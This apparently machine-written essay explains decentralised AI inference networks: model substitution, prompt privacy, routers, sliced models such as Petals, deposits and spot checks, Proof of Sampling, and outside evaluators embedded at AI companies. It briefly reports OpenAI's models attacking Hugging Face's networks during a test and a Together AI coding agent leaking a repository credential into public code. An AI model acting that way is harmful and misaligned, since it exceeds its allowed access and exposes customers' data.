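# Decentralised AI inference networks: who must be trusted, and what can be checked

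## What a decentralised inference network is and who can do harm in it

A decentralised inference network runs trained AI models on computers that belong to many independent owners. When someone uses an ordinary chatbot, one company controls the machines that produce the reply. In a decentralised network, the reply may come from a gaming PC, an otherwise idle university server or a rack in a commercial data centre, and the user may never learn which. Many of these networks pay the owners, often in cryptocurrency, while others have relied on volunteers.

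Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, argue for these networks because a few large providers set the prices, quotas, choice of models and terms of service, while processors in homes and small laboratories sit unused for much of the day. Qureshi (2024), a crypto investor, adds in *Don't Trust, Verify* that a user may not want a single company to collect all their usage data.

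Neither motive makes trust unnecessary, because some machine has to receive the prompt and compute the answer, and its owner may be careless or dishonest. Decentralisation changes who owns that machine and what anyone can do when something goes wrong.

### Weights, tokens and open models

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, the *weights*, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. Developers set the weights during training. *Inference* means running the trained model. The software splits the user's text (the prompt) into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through the model's layers in order to predict the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through every layer.

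Whether someone can do this at home depends on how much memory the model's weights take up. Qureshi gives the example of Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold.

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so a network of strangers can serve it. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights and decides which machines may run it. At OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model operators, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

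### One request, four routes

Take a user who wants a summary of a draft employment contract and asks for a particular open-weight model.

The user could run the model on their own computer. The contract then stays on that computer, and no outside operator can swap the model, because the user picked the file. The user still depends on whoever trained the model and wrote the software, but that is true however the model is run. The obstacle is memory. A computer with too little can keep the weights in slower storage and load the layers in turn, which engineers call *offloading*. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) puts the best case for offloading at 5.5 seconds per token with BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. At that speed, a 200-token summary takes over 18 minutes.

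Most people would send the contract to one company. *NanoZK* (2026), a proposal for cryptographic proofs of inference, describes this usual arrangement, in which the provider receives the prompt in readable form and the user has no independent assurance about which model runs. The provider might run a cheaper model, return a stored answer, or run the right model at lower precision, with each weight rounded to fewer digits. Borzunov and colleagues openly rounded BLOOM's weights from 16 bits to 8 to save memory, and its average score on three benchmarks went from 70.1 to 70.3. Such rounding is good engineering if disclosed, but an operator who does it while charging for the full-precision version is committing *model substitution*, and a user reading the summary could hardly tell.

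The company's reputation is the customer's main protection here, but the company may not own the machines. In November 2026, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* described firms that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it. Some of these firms had only just begun to buy their own chips.

A *router* adds another party. The user might send the contract to OpenRouter, which chooses among the operators that offer the model. By default, it weights them by the inverse square of their price, according to Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*. If two operators charge $1 and $2 per million tokens, their weights are 1 and ¼, so the cheaper one gets 80% of the traffic. This suits users who want low bills, but it also rewards operators for cutting costs, and users can't tell from a low price whether an operator runs its machines well or uses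 a smaller model.

The operator the router picks may be a middleman. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes Venice, an AI service with its own crypto tokens, as a reseller that can sit between the user and the provider whose machine does the work. A contract could thus pass from the user to a router, then to a reseller, and then to a provider that rents its hardware from someone else.

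Lastly, the user could use an *open network*, which anyone may join as an operator without approval. Lin and Zhang's Open Inference Market is a recent and explicit example, with a small live version named BeeNet. The user is the *requester*. A *gateway* receives the job and matches it with a *worker*, who contributes a GPU (the kind of chip that does a model's arithmetic). An *auditor* checks some of the jobs, and a *settler* releases payment after a waiting period.

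For the contract, it would go roughly as follows:

1. A worker has already signed a quote that states its hardware, models, hours and price, and has passed a test of whether it can deliver them.
2. The gateway picks that quote and signs a record of the job, which fixes the exact weights (by a digital fingerprint), the settings, the price and the deadline. The requester and the worker each keep a copy, so the gateway cannot quietly rewrite the terms.
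3. The worker runs the model and returns the summary. The worker and the gateway sign a receipt.
4. Only then does a public random number decide whether an auditor will examine the job. A worker caught cheating forfeits its unpaid earnings, which serve as its deposit.

The worker's owner can read the contract, as Lin and Zhang state. At first, their gateway sends a job to outside workers only if the requester has agreed. An audit can expose the contract to more people, because an auditor may need the original prompt to repeat the work. The service therefore keeps a copy of the prompt under restricted access until the period for challenges ends.

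Lin and Zhang argue that a useful service first needs someone accountable for delivering it, so one operator may hold several of the roles at the start and hand them over later. To a user, a new open network can therefore look much like a company that has outsourced its machines.

Owners can have a financial motive to cheat. At BeeNet's published prices, a worker earns $0.056 per million output tokens. Lin and Zhang estimate that the electricity for those tokens costs $0.078 if a 350-watt card handles one request at a time, and $0.005 if it handles many at once. An owner with a busy card makes a decent margin, but one with a quiet card loses money on every honest answer and could use less power by running a smaller model.

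In some networks, *evaluators* can cheat as well as workers. Evaluators are machines that score the answers, and their scores determine who gets paid. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) starts from the problem that if some evaluators are dishonest, they can bias the result even when every worker is honest.

### Whole models and slices of models

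Lin and Zhang's first market is for models that fit on a single consumer GPU. Each worker holds the whole model, so the network can't run a model too large for one member's machine. One signature covers the whole answer.

The alternative is to split the model into slices. Petals, which researchers at Yandex, HSE University, Hugging Face and elsewhere released in 2022, is the best-documented system of this kind. Each volunteer's server holds several consecutive layers. The user's computer turns the prompt into lists of numbers and sends them to a server that holds the first layers. That server runs its layers and sends the resulting numbers, called *intermediate values* (or activations), to a server that holds the next layers, and so on down the chain. The user's computer uses the final output to pick a token, then starts the next round.

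BLOOM at 16-bit precision takes up 352 gigabytes, so it needs 44 servers with 8 gigabytes of GPU memory each. The 8-bit rounding reduced that to 22. The messages are small, about 24 kilobytes per token for a model the size of GPT-3, so an ordinary broadband line can carry them. The main problem is delay, because every token has to be processed by each server in turn. In a simulated network of 12 servers, raising the round-trip time from under 5 to 100 milliseconds cut the speed on short texts from 1.24 tokens per second to 0.57. On 14 real servers across Europe and North America, Petals ran at 0.83 tokens per second. This was slow even for 2022, but over four times the highest speed possible with offloading.

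The follow-up paper, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), deals mainly with volunteers switching their machines off. In its design, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. If a server disappears halfway through an answer, the user's computer finds a replacement, sends it the stored inputs and carries on. The paper covers BLOOM and Llama 2 70B, and claims the same correctness guarantees as running the model locally.

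That promise covers servers that go offline, but not servers that return false results. The 2023 design includes checksums, which let the user's computer and the next server confirm that they received the same numbers, but not that the numbers are correct. The 2022 paper acknowledged that someone running a server might return false results to influence other people's outputs or, once rewards existed, to collect them without doing the work. It suggested that each server post a pledge, which it would lose if someone proved its results wrong and a trusted third party confirmed the mismatch. It also warned that servers with the first layers can recover the user's text from what they receive, and advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust.

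In 2023 volunteers were keeping a public Petals "swarm" running continuously. It is unclear whether enough of them remain to serve a large model today. Researchers still build on Petals' ideas. For instance, *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) tries to improve on its method of choosing the fastest chain of servers.

*An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the sliced design to machines that do not trust one another. Its framework, ODSI, assumes that no coordinator has special authority and no node has protected hardware. Nodes may fabricate outputs, withhold them, send conflicting messages to different peers or collect pay for work they skipped. Each node therefore signs a commitment to its inputs before it reveals its output, several nodes may repeat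 an important step, and a slower background system settles disputes and confiscates the deposits of nodes that cheat. Wang and colleagues claim only "bounded risk rather than absolute prevention of incorrect execution".

ODSI also assumes that no attacker controls most of the network's resources. It does not assume that intermediate values stay confidential, even though its introduction gives the privacy risk of sending prompts to remote data centres as a reason to decentralise.

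It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body behind many of the internet's technical standards), not a standard. Version 00 came out in March 2026, with an expiry date of 3 September 2026. The task force's rules allow people to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". The draft defines no message formats or protocols, so it is best read as a careful statement of the problem.

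### What the user is relying on

"Can I trust this network?" runs together four things, and a design can be good at one of them while doing nothing for another.

- *A correct answer*: the model the user asked for produced the output, and nobody altered it. (The model may still be mistaken about employment law.)
- *A private prompt*: nobody reads or keeps the contract without the user's agreement.
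- *A working service*: an answer arrives, on time, today and next month.
- *Someone who answers for harm*: a person or company that the user, a court or a regulator can find, and that can put things right.

The table lists who could break each one.

| | Own computer | One company's service | Router | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The user, through a bad download or faulty set-up | The company; the owner of machines it leases | The router; the chosen operator; any reseller behind it | The worker, or any one node in a sliced chain; the gateway; dishonest auditors or evaluators |
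| Private prompt | Anyone who breaks into the computer | The company's staff; an intruder; possibly the owner of leased machines | The router, the operator and any supplier that handles readable text | The worker's owner; the gateway; an auditor who repeats the job; in a sliced chain, above all the node with the first layers |
| Working service | The user; a hardware fault | The company, by outage, price rise or account ban | The router, even if every operator is running | The gateway; workers who leave; too few workers with the right model |
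| Someone who answers for harm | Nobody else is involved | The company, if it refuses, hides or goes bankrupt | Router and operator, if each blames the other | Everyone, if operators are only cryptographic keys and no company runs the gateway |

Adding machines affects each row differently, and helps most with keeping the service running. Lin and Zhang calculate that if three home computers are each available 90% of the time, at least one will be available 99.9% of the time, since all three are down only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. They add that real failures tend to happen at the same time, so the true figure will be lower.

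When a model is split across a chain of servers, one bad slice spoils the result, so a longer chain is less likely to give a correct answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each server is honest with 99% probability, independently of the rest. All the servers in a chain of 22 are then honest about 80% of the time, and in a chain of 44 about 64%. Having several machines repeat the same work and comparing their results would catch many of the false ones. But every machine that repeats the work from the start has to see the prompt, and one dishonest machine is enough to breach privacy. Recovery from breakdowns in Petals has the same side effect, because if the server with the first layers drops out, its replacement receives the whole conversation so far.

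A router has power over the working service because an operator may have no other way to reach users. This is easy to overlook because the router offers users many alternatives. Phala, a provider that runs models on protected hardware able to certify the code it has loaded, received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter in the month up to 11 November 2026, which was most of its traffic. Miller reports that this traffic fell to zero after OpenRouter disconnected Phala.

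### How much traffic there is

EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) gives the largest recent figure for anything resembling this sector, 7.5 times the same group's figure for January.

The sector is small compared with the router market. OpenRouter handled 790 trillion tokens in October, or about 25.5 trillion a day, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The seven providers' total of 226 billion a day is 0.9% of that. This is not strictly a market share, because EconoTimes does not say how much of the 226 billion passed through OpenRouter. Galaxy, a digital-asset firm, reported a similar figure in July 2026, when it found that crypto-based providers had served between 0.5% and 1% of OpenRouter's daily tokens over the previous three months. Galaxy trades in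 Venice's tokens and says it may hold them, so it had little reason to understate the sector's size.

The providers have also grown more slowly than the market. OpenRouter's October volume was nearly 25 times its January volume, while the providers' combined volume was 7.5 times its January level. Dividing the group's October volume by 7.5 gives about 30 billion tokens a day in January, when OpenRouter processed about a trillion. If the two counts are comparable, the group's volume fell from roughly 3% of OpenRouter's to 0.9% in nine months.

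A service can also be called "crypto-native" without running on independently owned machines. Venice, the only one of the seven that EconoTimes names, accounted for about 87 billion of the daily tokens in October through OpenRouter alone. It is a shareholder-owned company that raised $65 million in June and resells other providers' work. Galaxy describes two services, Chutes and AkashML, that let anyone plug in a GPU, but it is not stated whether they are among the seven. Without Venice, the other six handled at most 139 billion tokens a day, or about 0.5% of OpenRouter's volume. It is unknown how much of that ran on independently owned machines.

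OpenRouter's figures can understate or overstate a provider's share of AI use. Venice reported 100 billion tokens across all its access points on 23 June, ten times what it handled through OpenRouter, but the figures also leave out everyone who uses a large AI company's own app. For now, a user is much more likely to encounter an unfamiliar operator through a router than by joining an open network. The number of providers behind OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 over the year, and 250 trillion tokens passed through it in the last full week of November.

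## The case for one named company that answers for the service

Most people who use AI do so through a large company's app, so they have already chosen whom to trust. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). There is a good argument for this choice. The user with the employment contract can't watch the machine at work, whether it belongs to OpenAI or to a stranger with a gaming PC, but they can choose an operator that would suffer for cheating them and is able to repair its mistakes.

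### What a company can lose

Suppose an operator saves *s* dollars a month by secretly running a cheaper model. Each month there is a probability *p* that someone catches it, and exposure would cost it *L* dollars in lost customers, damages and fines. On average, cheating pays only if *s* is greater than *p* × *L*. If a company could save $1 million a month but would lose $200 million if exposed (both figures are invented), it does better to stay honest as long as the monthly chance of exposure is above 0.5%.

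For an established company, *L* includes years of future sales. A worker on Lin and Zhang's BeeNet stands to lose its unpaid earnings, which come to $5.60 for 100 million output tokens. The worker also gains little by cheating, so the small loss doesn't by itself show that the deterrent is weak. More importantly, someone known only by a cryptographic key may be able to start again under a new one, which a company with offices, staff and shareholders can't easily do.

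A contract can raise *L* further, and it gives the customer one party to complain to. If a chain of 22 volunteer servers returns a garbled summary, someone has to work out which server was at fault. A customer of a single company can leave that to the company.

This reasoning is weak if nobody outside the company can detect the cheaper model, because *p* is then close to zero and so is *p* × *L*, however famous the company. Tests for model substitution are one way to raise *p*. Fear of exposure also does little to prevent accidents.

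After an accident, a company has staff and records to investigate it with. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test. In a notice updated on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were to publish their own account. The models were not serving a customer's request, but any such investigation needs complete logs and people whose job is to read them. In an open network, the logs may be spread across hundreds of machines whose owners are free to switch them off.

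### Examiners inside the company

A company can also raise *p* by giving outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

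EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside banks. The company can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

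This was a change from the older terms under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

On 5 November METR published two documents based on much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Few companies would choose to have that published, so its publication is some evidence that METR can disagree in public.

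The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

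A committee of the UK Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

So the public now has to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its disagreement. That disagreement counts against the idea that METR is a rubber stamp, but Anthropic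 can still revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had already published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and wrote there that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

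Transluce's staff have access to a few models for six weeks. OpenAI approves each person and decides on any request for more access. It can also request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

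Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

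In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the pre-approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems fair.

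A more basic problem for the person with the employment contract is that none of these examiners has been assigned to check whether a company keeps a customer's prompt or serves the model it advertises. OpenAI says its first assessments cover alignment (roughly, whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's November documents are about automated research.

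Those questions should be easier to answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A promise to delete prompts after processing is much closer to a claim an auditor can check. The METR and OpenAI arrangements show that a company can admit examiners, and it could also let them inspect its prompt storage.

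A regulator that can issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) could ask a company directly about prompt storage. The company couldn't set the terms of a subpoena the way OpenAI set the terms of Transluce's access. A subpoena must be served on someone, and a company with an office is much easier to find than an operator known only by a cryptographic key. Customers may still learn little unless the regulator publishes its findings or brings a case.

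### What customers still can't see

Cox reported in 404 Media in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. The article draws on leaked internal documents and real ChatGPT prompts. Contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several possible replies. This is meant to improve the model, for instance by making it less sycophantic.

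The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked about before, which in some cases includes where the person may live. OpenAI filters the conversations to remove personal information, but acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. An employment contract could therefore reach a contractor with all the names removed, or with one or two left in. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

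A named company did this deliberately, and no one had broken in. Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine it.

On 21 November, Together AI, which runs open-weight models for other businesses and developers, published a notice entitled *Security event: prompt leakage for requests in June and July of 2026*. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code, and an outsider used it to download the samples. They came from requests to three models, mostly on four days between 24 June and 14 July. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets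 found in the prompts.

Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list a breach at Fireworks, another company that runs models for businesses. The breach affected Uber, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Notion, which makes a note-taking app. Someone who types into Cursor or Notion has an account with that company and may never have heard of Fireworks. A prompt sent to a familiar company may therefore be handled partly or entirely by another one.

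### How much it helps that the failures had an owner

A defender of named companies can reply that all three failures became public and that each had someone to blame. Together gave the cause, the models and the dates, and OpenAI had to explain its filter to a reporter. An anonymous worker who copied the employment contract would not publish a notice. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that, after the security firm Dragos found leaks at several providers, the router removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. Anthropic now has listed shares, and Nanos and colleagues note that it must promptly disclose material information to investors.

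The case for a named company is strong if the user mainly wants someone to answer for harm. It is weaker for privacy, because a company can cancel a stolen password or pay compensation but can't make a contract secret again after a stranger has read it.

The companies also deserve only part of the credit for the publicity, because outsiders supplied much of *p* in the earlier sum. Cox relied on leaks. In the Dragos case, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that none of the three breached providers knew until the researchers told them, although the earliest breach had begun in mid-July. Together's stolen samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers, and its notice came out the same week as Dragos's findings, more than four months after the last of the four main dates.

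OpenRouter says not all affected providers have posted publicly. By 1 December it had still not named the three it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The customers OpenRouter notified know that something happened to their prompts, but people choosing a provider today have less information, and a provider that is never named may lose little of its reputation.

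Good records make a company attractive because they help it trace a fault and tell the right customers, but they can also leak, as records of customers' prompts did at Together. Storing nothing would limit what a thief could take, but would also leave less evidence for an investigator. Keeping the time, the model and the customer's account number, but not the text, would preserve some of the benefit at lower risk.

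Finally, these cases don't show how often companies fail compared with open networks. Reporters, researchers and regulators can easily identify and investigate a company like OpenAI. If someone on an open network copied a few hundred prompts from their home PC, it is quite possible that nobody noticed. A long list of company scandals is therefore weak evidence that strangers' machines are safer.

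## The case for open networks policed by deposits and spot checks

An honest, careful company that is easy to find can still stop serving its customers overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it called the order a misunderstanding.

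CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reported the end of the dispute on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). Customers had gone without it for nearly three weeks.

### A service that no single party can withdraw

Supporters of open networks saw the shutdown as proof of what they had argued for years. Because anyone may join, another operator can take over when one leaves, refuses certain prompts or doubles its price. A government that wants to stop the service has to find and pressure the operators one by one, possibly in dozens of countries.

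Jake Brukhman, head of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, says in The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* that AI users' "access to AI is at will", meaning the will of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and of the government. Erik Voorhees, who founded Venice, posted, "There's a reason we built Venice." Illia Polosukhin, co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR Protocol, thinks the US government has shown that it can ban any American internet product on a whim.

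All three had a financial interest in the outcome. CoinFund invests in decentralised AI start-ups, and NEAR's token had a market value of about $2.9 billion. Venice's token rose about 14% within a day of the order, according to The Block's *Venice and Morpheus tokens climb* (2026). Venice is also an odd example, because a government could serve an order on the company as easily as on Anthropic.

An open network could not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic does not publish the weights, so the argument applies only to open-weight models. Delphi Digital's *Decentralized Inference* (2026), written by an analyst who holds tokens in some of the projects it covers, imagines a more suitable example. A Chinese developer releases an open-weight model as good as Mythos, and the US government bans companies from serving it. The big cloud companies comply, OpenRouter declines to list it and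 Hugging Face takes the files down. But thousands of copies already exist, and a network with no central authority keeps serving the model. The analyst considers this protection against censorship the main reason to build such networks, ahead of cheap inference and privacy.

If a model fits on a home computer, a user with a saved copy can keep running it after a ban without a network. The network matters for models too large for a home computer, which Petals could run only very slowly. Delphi Digital describes a 2026 demonstration by a project called c0mpute, which split a model with 744 billion weights across seven professional graphics cards in six US states and produced about 30 tokens per second, fast enough to read along with. But the project's code was only days old, and nobody outside the project had yet tested the system with many users at once.

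The argument also requires that users can reach the operators without going through one company. If only one party runs the gateway on Lin and Zhang's BeeNet, for example, that party can withdraw the service, refuse a prompt or change the price. Delphi Digital suggests checking whether each step of a request is decentralised. It mentions MeshLLM, a network whose machines find each other without a central server.

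Developers can still stop publishing new weights. For *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (Decentralization Research Center, 2026), Vance-Law and Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to the big AI companies. They conclude that working alternatives exist in every area except chip manufacturing and the training of the most advanced models. An open network can keep old models available indefinitely, but it relies on a few well-funded developers for new ones.

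Some supporters are uneasy about open access to powerful models. Qureshi, whose firm invests in crypto, told The Defiant that the real aims are self-sovereignty and resistance to censorship, and that decentralisation is only a means to those ends. He also compared a powerful, unrestricted model to a bazooka and said he does not want North Korea to have Mythos.

### How large a deposit has to be

If a network keeps running through a ban, its users depend on strangers whom they can't sue and may never identify. Supporters argue that the network can make cheating unprofitable, so it doesn't matter much who the strangers are.

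Hyperbolic, a company that sells access to other people's GPUs, explains the idea with train tickets. A ticket costs $10, inspectors check one passenger in ten, and the fine for travelling without a ticket is $100. A fare-dodger then pays an average of $10 per ride in fines, the same as the ticket price. If the fine were slightly higher, dodging would cost more on average than buying a ticket.

In an inference network, the fine comes out of a deposit, or *stake*, that the operator hands over in advance. Say that cheating on a job gains the operator *g*, that the network checks each job with probability *p*, and that a cheat who is caught gains nothing and loses a stake *S*. The cheat keeps *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *S* with probability *p*, so honesty pays when

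*pS* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

A company with a reputation to lose faces a similar calculation. But its customers have to hope that a reporter or researcher notices the cheating, while a network can set *p* by rule.

If cheating gains a node 1 cent per job and the network checks 1% of jobs, the stake *S* must exceed 99 cents. A node that cheats on every job completes 99 jobs, on average, before its first check, and so gains 99 cents.

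Now suppose somebody offers the operator $1,000 to leave one clause out of the summary of the employment contract. At the same checking rate, *S* must exceed $99,000.

If spot checks cover 1% of jobs, they have about a 95% chance of catching a node that cheats on 300 jobs in a row (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but only a 1% chance of catching a single false answer. Deposits and spot checks therefore work well against an operator who runs a cheaper model all day to save electricity, but badly against one who answers correctly for months and then gives one false answer for a large reward.

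BeeNet's figures fit this pattern. After producing 100 million output tokens, a worker has $5.60 in unpaid earnings at stake. If BeeNet audited 1% of jobs (a rate chosen here for illustration), the risk of losing that money would deter cheating for any gain up to about 5.7 cents per job. A 1,000-token answer earns the worker less than a hundredth of a cent, so skimping on the work isn't worth the risk, but taking a $1,000 bribe would be. A worker who has just joined has no unpaid earnings to lose, which is a good reason to audit newcomers more often.

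A network could require a $99,000 stake from everyone, but this would exclude most people with a gaming PC, who are the reason for having an open network. It could instead check more often. If it checked half of all jobs, a stake just over $1,000 would deter the $1,000 lie, but the network would have to do 50% more computing.

In Qureshi's *Don't Trust, Verify*, the user decides how many nodes should run each request and pays for all of them. A node that disagrees with the rest loses its stake. Qureshi considers this approach the simplest and probably the cheapest, but "in principle the least secure", because a majority of the nodes could agree to cheat.

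### Proof of Sampling

The best-known attempt to turn the inequality into a working protocol comes from Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*. Both worked at Hyperbolic, which now uses the method. Their version for AI inference goes as follows:

1. The user signs a request, pays a fee and sends the request to a randomly chosen server, A.
2. A returns a signed answer with its *hash*, a short fingerprint of the text.
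3. With probability *p*, the protocol picks a second server, B, at random. Otherwise it pays A a reward *R*, and the job is over.
4. If the protocol has picked B, the user sends B the same request, and B returns its own signed answer and hash.
5. The user compares the hashes. If they match, both servers receive *R*, and the user gets part of the fee back.
6. If they differ, the user publishes both hashes, and the two servers publish the user's request. All the nodes in the network vote on who cheated, and a verdict needs a two-thirds majority.
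7. A server found to have cheated loses *S*, and the honest one receives *R*. An honest user gets the fee back plus a third of *S*. A user found to have cheated pays a penalty too.

A server doesn't know in advance whether its answer will be checked. An honest server receives a payment *R* and spends *C* on computing, so it earns *R* − *C*. A server that makes up its answer spends nothing, but it receives *R* only if nobody checks and loses its deposit *S* if somebody does. If the probability of a check is *p*, it earns (1 − *p*)*R* − *pS* on average. Honesty therefore earns more when *p*(*R* + *S*) > *C*.

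Zhang and Wang then allow for collusion. Suppose the owner of A controls a fraction *r* of all the nodes. With probability *r*, B will be one of them and will back up the false answer, so an honest check follows only *p*(1 − *r*) of the time. Their condition becomes

*p* > *C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)).

In their example, *r* is 10%, *R* is 1.2 times *C*, and *S* is 150 times *C*, so the network needs to check only 0.735% of jobs. They prove that above this rate the system has only one *Nash equilibrium* (a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour), and that everyone is honest in it.

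Without collusion, this is the simple inequality in different notation. A cheat saves *C*, the cost of the computing it skipped, but if caught it loses its stake and the profit *R* − *C* it would have made honestly. Zhang and Wang add an allowance for collusion and a rule that settles who does the checking and what they earn.

The equilibrium assumes, among other things, that the cheat gains nothing beyond the fee. Zhang and Wang's general theorem allows for larger gains, but the version for AI inference sets the gain equal to *R*. If the false summary is worth $1,000, the stake must be about $150,000 at a checking rate of 0.735% with 10% collusion. The stake in their example is 150 times the cost of computing, or $1.50 for a job that costs one cent to run.

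They also assume that two servers that are not colluding will never give matching answers unless both are honest. This requires every honest machine to produce exactly the same output, which is hard to arrange on different graphics cards. The assumption would also fail if most operators independently downloaded the same popular compressed version of the model because it is cheaper to run. Given the same random seed, their answers would match and pass the checks. An operator who ran the full model would give different answers, and would face a vote by nodes that mostly run the compressed one. Everyone cheating could therefore also be an equilibrium.

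In the paper, B is chosen at random from the whole network, whereas Hyperbolic says its live service repeats the sampled work on "trusted validator nodes". This is a sensible way to avoid colluding checkers, but users then have to trust whoever chose the validators, and a single company may again decide which answers are correct.

Hyperbolic also checks an operator less often as its reputation and stake grow. That saves money on checking reliable operators, but it also helps an operator who plans to behave well for a year and then return one false result that costs a customer a lot of money.

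### Why checkers stop checking

Proof of Sampling was a response to an older approach, called *optimistic*, in which the network accepts every answer unless a watcher challenges it within a set period. *Don't Trust, Verify* explains that this works as long as one honest watcher is paying attention. But each watcher re-runs every request, so with ten watchers the user pays more than ten times the cost of a single run.

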